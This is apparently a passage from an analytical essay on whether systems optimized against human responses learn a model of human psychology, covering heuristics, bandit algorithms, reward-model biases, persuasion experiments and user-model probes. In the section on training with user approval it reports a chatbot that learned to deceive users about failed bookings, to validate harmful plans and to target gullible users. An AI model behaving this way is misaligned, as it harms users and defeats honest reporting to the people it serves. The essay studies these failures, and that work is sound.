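Newell complained in 1973 that his field was producing isolated findings, each with its own model. He proposed building a single system to explain many of them with the same mechanisms. The best-known results are Soar and ACT-R, computer models of the mind that use the same basic machinery for memory, learning and action in every task. But Oh and Gobet note that modelling a new kind of experiment typically still requires new components. That could mean that the theories are unfinished, or that the mind uses different methods for different problems.

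Others, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, describe the mind as a toolbox of heuristics, simple rules that each suit certain situations. One rule, "take the best", is to decide using only the most reliable piece of evidence that separates the options. Another is to count the points in favour of each option.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study a choice where two rules, take-the-best and counting, can lead to different answers. Participants compared two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. If only the most reliable expert likes product A and only the two least reliable like product B, a participant using take-the-best would choose A because the most reliable expert likes it, while one using counting would choose B because more experts like it.

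An AI model suggested that people count the experts favouring each option and use the best expert to break ties. This rule described people better than any of the three in the original study, but much less well than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the new rule missed, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A blend of the two heuristics fitted the data about as well as Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, the blend scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the tie-breaking rule 181.7.

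Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics rather than simply adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert. But their blend of heuristics is also a weighted sum. Take-the-best gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and counting gives each a weight of 1. An equal mixture gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which favour B. A mixture with 80 per cent take-the-best gives weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which favour A. The same formula describes a person who blends two heuristics and a person who has one rule with adjustable weights, so a good fit can't show which method the participant uses. The same problem arises in the disagreement over whether language models add with tricks or with an algorithm.

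Studies of risk give some support to both sides. In work from 2021 described by Oh and Gobet, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 problems involving risky choices. Without any theory built in, the network learned a compact regularity, the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each extra pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. But it also captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed, including ways in which the value of an outcome depends on its context. A later study of 90,000 decisions in 2,400 strategic games likewise found that how carefully people reason about an opponent varies between games more than theories with fixed settings can explain.

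Another approach is to ask whether the same people are cautious, or self-controlled, in every task. If one trait influenced all these choices, a single number per person would help to predict them all. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 allows a direct test of this, because neither links the same person's data across several experiments.

Psych-201 provides indirect evidence against a strong general trait that questionnaires can measure. Binz and colleagues gave language models the available information about each participant, such as age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This had a tiny effect on predictions, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, whereas information about such a trait should have helped more. But the models may have used the information poorly, or a participant's earlier choices may already have revealed most of it.

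The two views may also be compatible. Binz and colleagues expect future models of the mind to contain both general and specialized parts. People could share the same memory and learning machinery but use it to run many separate rules. This would fit Newell's idea of a unified theory, but it wouldn't be the unified psychology the argument requires, because knowing the shared machinery wouldn't be enough to work out what Anna does when she learns of the hoax.

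If the mind is a patchwork of separate rules, its shortest accurate description is a list of those rules, with some account of when people use each one. Even a perfect compressor could produce nothing simpler, so step 3 of the argument would be false. The list could still be a very good model of people, and might include a rule that Anna doesn't share stories she knows to be false.

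## Systems optimized against human responses

A system that only predicts people, like Centaur, has to be right about what they will do. A feed or a chatbot that trains on approval has to find the action that gets the best response, which can take much less knowledge. Suppose a news site shows each of two headlines to 10,000 readers. The first gets 500 clicks and the second gets 600. The site should use the second headline, even though it still doesn't know which readers will click or why that headline works.

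Good prediction can also be useless for influence, which depends on how much an action changes what people do. A network might predict almost perfectly that Anna will share accusations against a politician she dislikes. But if she shares them however the site presents them, the prediction won't get the site any more shares.

### Optimizers with nothing to compress

Comparing headlines this way is called A/B testing. A bandit algorithm automates such tests by mostly showing the option with the best record so far and occasionally trying the others. A simple one stores two numbers for each option, its showings and its clicks. If a headline has 59 clicks from 999 showings and the next reader clicks, its click rate rises from 5.9 to 6 per cent.

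The algorithm stores two numbers for each headline, so it stores twenty for ten headlines, whether there are a thousand readers or a billion. It stores nothing about individual readers and has no network for weight decay to simplify. More data only make the ten scores more accurate. The algorithm can become very good at getting clicks without coming any closer to a model of human psychology. Optimization against many people is therefore not enough for the argument from grokking, because the optimizer must also be able to represent such a model and be under some pressure to do so.

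Some commercial systems combine optimizers that have many parameters to compress with optimizers that have none. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how staff at Meta trained a reward model, a network that scores outputs, and used it to train a language model that writes advertisements. The staff also ran A/B tests, which have no parameters.

### Training on users' approval

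Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when it is trained to win its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved safely in nearly all their tests before this training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones, stopping when the ratings no longer rose.

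The simulated users wanted emotional support, a booking, advice on a risky decision, or agreement about politics. When they rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds. For example, it encouraged harmful plans and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

In another experiment on emotional support, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful validation. The chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with the rest.

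Even such a small minority can matter. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and the chatbot gains one point by pandering to a susceptible user and loses one by pandering to anyone else. Pandering to everybody then averages −0.96 points per user, pandering to nobody averages 0, and pandering only to the susceptible users averages +0.02. Nothing counteracts that small gain as long as the chatbot can tell the users apart. If it also pandered to slightly more than 2 per cent of the ordinary users, its losses would outweigh the gain.

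The chatbot could easily tell these users apart because its input included a "memory" of each one, which described some as gullible and others as independent. A rule that checks for such a description is enough to do this, without any account of why gullible people respond as they do.

Follow-up experiments in which half the users were susceptible suggested that the chatbot could identify them by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first messages, or by differences that emerged only in their second. If an arbitrary trait is enough, the chatbot doesn't need to understand gullibility to exploit it. The subtle differences are harder to reduce to a single marker, and in some of these settings the chatbot had slightly more trouble telling users apart.

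The speed of the change also suggests that training redirected what Llama had already learned from text, since a few rounds seem too little training to build a theory of users from scratch. And because the users were language models, what the chatbot learned about them may not be true of people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general, but think it is plausible for some minorities of users.

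One result does look like an understanding of users, though trial and error could also have produced it. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began nudging users away from booking at all. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about an error, so training would favour any reply that avoided the subject and got past the filter.

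### Length, lists and flattery

Paid raters are harder to target, because a chatbot generally has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answers. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers raters will prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is therefore a network optimized to match the judgments of many people, and researchers can test what it has learned.

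*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four reward models over-valued length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest much the same. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three judgments per pair.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs overall, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15 per cent, because people liked lists too. The reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, but three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

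Such preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. A network with no other information about the answers would best predict these choices by always picking the one with jargon, so a slight preference among people can become a fixed rule in the network. In the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

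These are tricks in the sense used here. Raters may have liked some technical answers because they were precise, and a network that represented this reason would not reward jargon that adds nothing. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only features they already suspected, so their results don't show how much of a reward model's judgment consists of tricks.

### What works in persuasion experiments

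Experiments on persuasion measure influence on real people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers compared several ways of making the models more persuasive:

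| Change | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Increasing the model's scale tenfold | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing its replies with a reward model, in open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing its replies with a reward model, in models already tuned by their developers | 0.63 |

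The information about listeners included their initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and political party. None of the three ways of using this information added more than one point. Two prompts based on theories of persuasion, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (inviting listeners to talk about their experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across prompts, each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points.

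Personalization will add little if the same argument works best on nearly everyone. Suppose one argument moves everybody by 10 points, while another moves four-fifths of people by 9 points and the rest by 12. Giving each person the argument that works better on them raises the average only from 10 points to 10.4.

The 0.43 figure doesn't measure everything a model of the listener might contribute, though, because even without a profile the language models could read what the listener said during the conversation. Conversations moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message did. Some of that advantage may come from fitting replies to the listener, although a conversation also has room for more claims.

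The reward model raises the same possibility. It used the conversation so far to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the listener's mind most. In open models, this added 2.32 points but only 1.15 claims per conversation. If the rate of 0.30 points per claim applies here, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points, and most of the gain came from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or a better fit with the listener. The reward model was trained directly on how people's opinions changed, so it would be useful to know what it learned.

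Later experiments strengthen the case that making many claims is a trick that works broadly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

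The number of claims, averaged within each condition, explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 human and AI conditions. The unrestricted AI also had a clear advantage in 45 of 49 groups of listeners, as we would expect from a method that needs little adjustment to the person.

Giving people information about an issue works less well for getting them to act than for changing their attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran experiments with 14,779 people, who could sign real petitions after talking to an AI. Of eight strategies, giving information was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model choose among several techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

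The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. This is limited evidence that attitude change and signing have separate mechanisms, because all eight strategies increased signing by fairly similar amounts. But attitudes also changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who did. A model of how beliefs and desires lead to action should cover both cases, whereas a system that had only learned what changes opinions would choose the wrong method for a petition.

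Some evidence favours modelling the listener. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews conflicting results, reports that messages suited to a person's personality or values can work better than generic ones, and that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) reports that donations in simulated fundraising conversations were highest for a system that used an estimate of the listener's personality at each turn.

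Training against a single listener can also teach methods that work on others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to persuade one language model and found that the small model became better at persuading two others. It had evidently learned more than the quirks of the model it trained against, but a trick that works on many models would transfer too.

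The most successful known method for changing opinions is largely one broad trick. Several tricks work about equally well for getting signatures, and a mixture works slightly better. A good model of the listener might still beat all of them, but current systems gain little from the personal details such a model would use.

### Models of the user inside chatbots

Chatbots represent some things about the people they talk to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on the internal state of Llama-2-Chat. The probes identified a user's age group, gender, education and economic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy.

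The users, however, were language models playing roles. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) showed that a simple classifier could reach 92 to 98 per cent accuracy using only short sequences from the text of the conversations. The probes' accuracy therefore neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user.

Changing the chatbot's internal state gives better evidence. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When Chen and colleagues shifted its state towards a user of low economic status, it said there were no direct flights. Its answers evidently depend on something like the user's wealth. But the link from "poor" to "cheap flights" is a stereotype, which the chatbot could apply as a shortcut without modeling what the user wants.

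In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more complete user model in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One copy of a model read a conversation, and the researchers compressed its internal state into 128 numbers. A second copy, which never saw the conversation, received these numbers and had to answer questions about the user as the first copy would. The 128 numbers preserved nearly all the information that linear probes could read about 13 attributes, such as education, mood and trust in AI.

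In Llama, editing the numbers changed 78 per cent of answers about the chosen attribute, although it also changed 37 per cent of answers about the others. The three models organized the information in partly similar ways. After rotating two models' numbers into alignment, the researchers could move a description of a user from one model to the other. When the two models had disagreed, the second model's answer changed to match the first's 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent after a random rotation.

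This is fairly close to a compact model of people that different systems share. But Holmov and colleagues chose both the 13 attributes and the size of the summary, so some of the compactness comes from their choices. Four of the attributes, including hostility and distrust of AI, lay along nearly the same direction, and moving along it changed how often the model refused requests. Using one direction for four traits saves space but may make it harder to distinguish a polite sceptic from a hostile enthusiast.

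The summary may also miss parts of the user model that the 13 questions didn't cover. Probe results can depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on short texts in which users introduced themselves. Holmov and colleagues built similar probes, which worked almost perfectly on explicit descriptions but badly on natural conversations.

To predict what Anna does when she learns of the hoax, a network needs to track what she believes, not just a list of attributes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested two models on stories in which a character may hold a false belief. Probes could read both what the character believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe.

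According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), shifting the models' internal state along these directions changed how well they answered questions about beliefs, even in tasks not used to train the probe, as we would expect from a general representation of belief. But the representation of the character's belief also changed with irrelevant wording, while the representation of the observer's belief stayed fairly stable. The review adds that models that correctly state what someone believes don't always act accordingly.

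*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a language model keeps a folk-psychological model of its user, one based on everyday notions such as belief and desire, because this is an efficient way to predict the user. It is certainly more efficient than predicting the activity of the user's brain, but it is harder to tell whether it is more efficient than a collection of separate tricks, which would also be far simpler than a brain.

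The source of these representations is also uncertain. All these models had learned from vast amounts of human text, including novels and online arguments, and none of the studies compared a model before and after training on approval. The representations may come entirely from that text rather than from optimization against people.

A model of people can help a system that has to act with them. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play a cooperative cooking game. Agents that practised with a model of human play later cooperated better with people than agents that practised with copies of themselves. But the researchers supplied that model, which had been trained to imitate recorded human moves. It could improve cooperation without explaining why people made those moves.

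### A theorem about competent agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a world model. Here a world model is the probability that each action, in each state of the environment, leads to each possible next state. An observer can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside it.

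The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an agent will show Anna ten accusations and must first commit to one of two outcomes: that she shares at most k of them, or that she shares more than k. If she has a 70 per cent chance of sharing each one, the chance that she shares at most six is 35 per cent, and the chance that she shares at most seven is 62 per cent. The best agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is six and "at most k" when k is seven. An observer who sees the agent switch there can estimate Anna's chance of sharing each accusation at about 70 per cent.

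For a true probability P, the error of the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 steps and 0.01 for goals with 5,001.

But Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on the immediate result of its next action without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Intuitively, such an agent only has to know which action is best, so it should choose the same post whether two posts' chances of a click are 6 and 5 per cent or 90 and 10. A feed that maximizes only the next click may be close to this case, whereas one that tries to keep users for years is closer to an agent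 with longer-term goals.

An agent with long-term goals can still have large gaps in its model. If it can handle only a limited number of steps, the theorem allows even a perfect agent to fail to model very unlikely events. A feed could therefore perform well on nearly every day of Anna's life and still fail to predict what she does when she learns of a hoax.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, but a feed has no direct access to Anna's beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and to agents that choose partly at random. It also reduces the number of goals an agent must handle.

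The world model need not be compact or unified, because the theorem concerns the information in the agent's choices, and a lookup table can hold that information. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table would have ten million entries, one for every combination of state, action and next state. A collection of separate heuristics would also satisfy the theorem if it gave accurate probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different components of the world at different levels of abstraction.

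Two of the theorem's other assumptions fit people badly. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other, but Anna can't return to never having heard of the hoax. The other is that the probabilities stay the same.

### People who adapt, and responses that nobody sees

Unlike the table for clock arithmetic, which doesn't change when a network learns it, people may get tired of a style of headline or learn to distrust it. There is little direct evidence on how they adapt to AI systems. The closest comes from the comparison with expert persuaders, in which Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This doesn't show that participants had become harder to persuade, because they may simply have drifted back to their old opinions.

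People's adaptation to a system could favour either tricks or a general mechanism. When a headline style stops working, a bandit algorithm that gives more weight to recent clicks can switch to another without representing boredom or distrust. A system with a good model of both could anticipate the change, which would be an advantage if people adapt in regular ways. But grokking can take a very long time, even on a fixed table. If people's responses change before it happens, a network may keep replacing its tricks and never learn a general mechanism.

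The feedback is also incomplete. Each arithmetic example came with the right answer, but a feed records only how Anna responds to the post it showed her, not how she would have responded to a different post at that moment. Chatbot developers have the same problem when they rely on users, who generally give a thumbs up or down to one reply instead of comparing two.

A system can get around this by trying different actions on different people, which works well for learning average effects. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 5 per cent click rate from a 6 per cent one takes about 8,000 readers per headline. A single reader will never provide that many trials, so the system has to rely on what it has learned from other people. This favours shared knowledge over separate records for each person, but that shared knowledge can be as simple as "the second headline works better".

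Once the system has found something that works, it also has less to gain from trying anything else. If it stops showing Anna accusations after someone has debunked them, it will never get data on whether she would have shared a debunked one.
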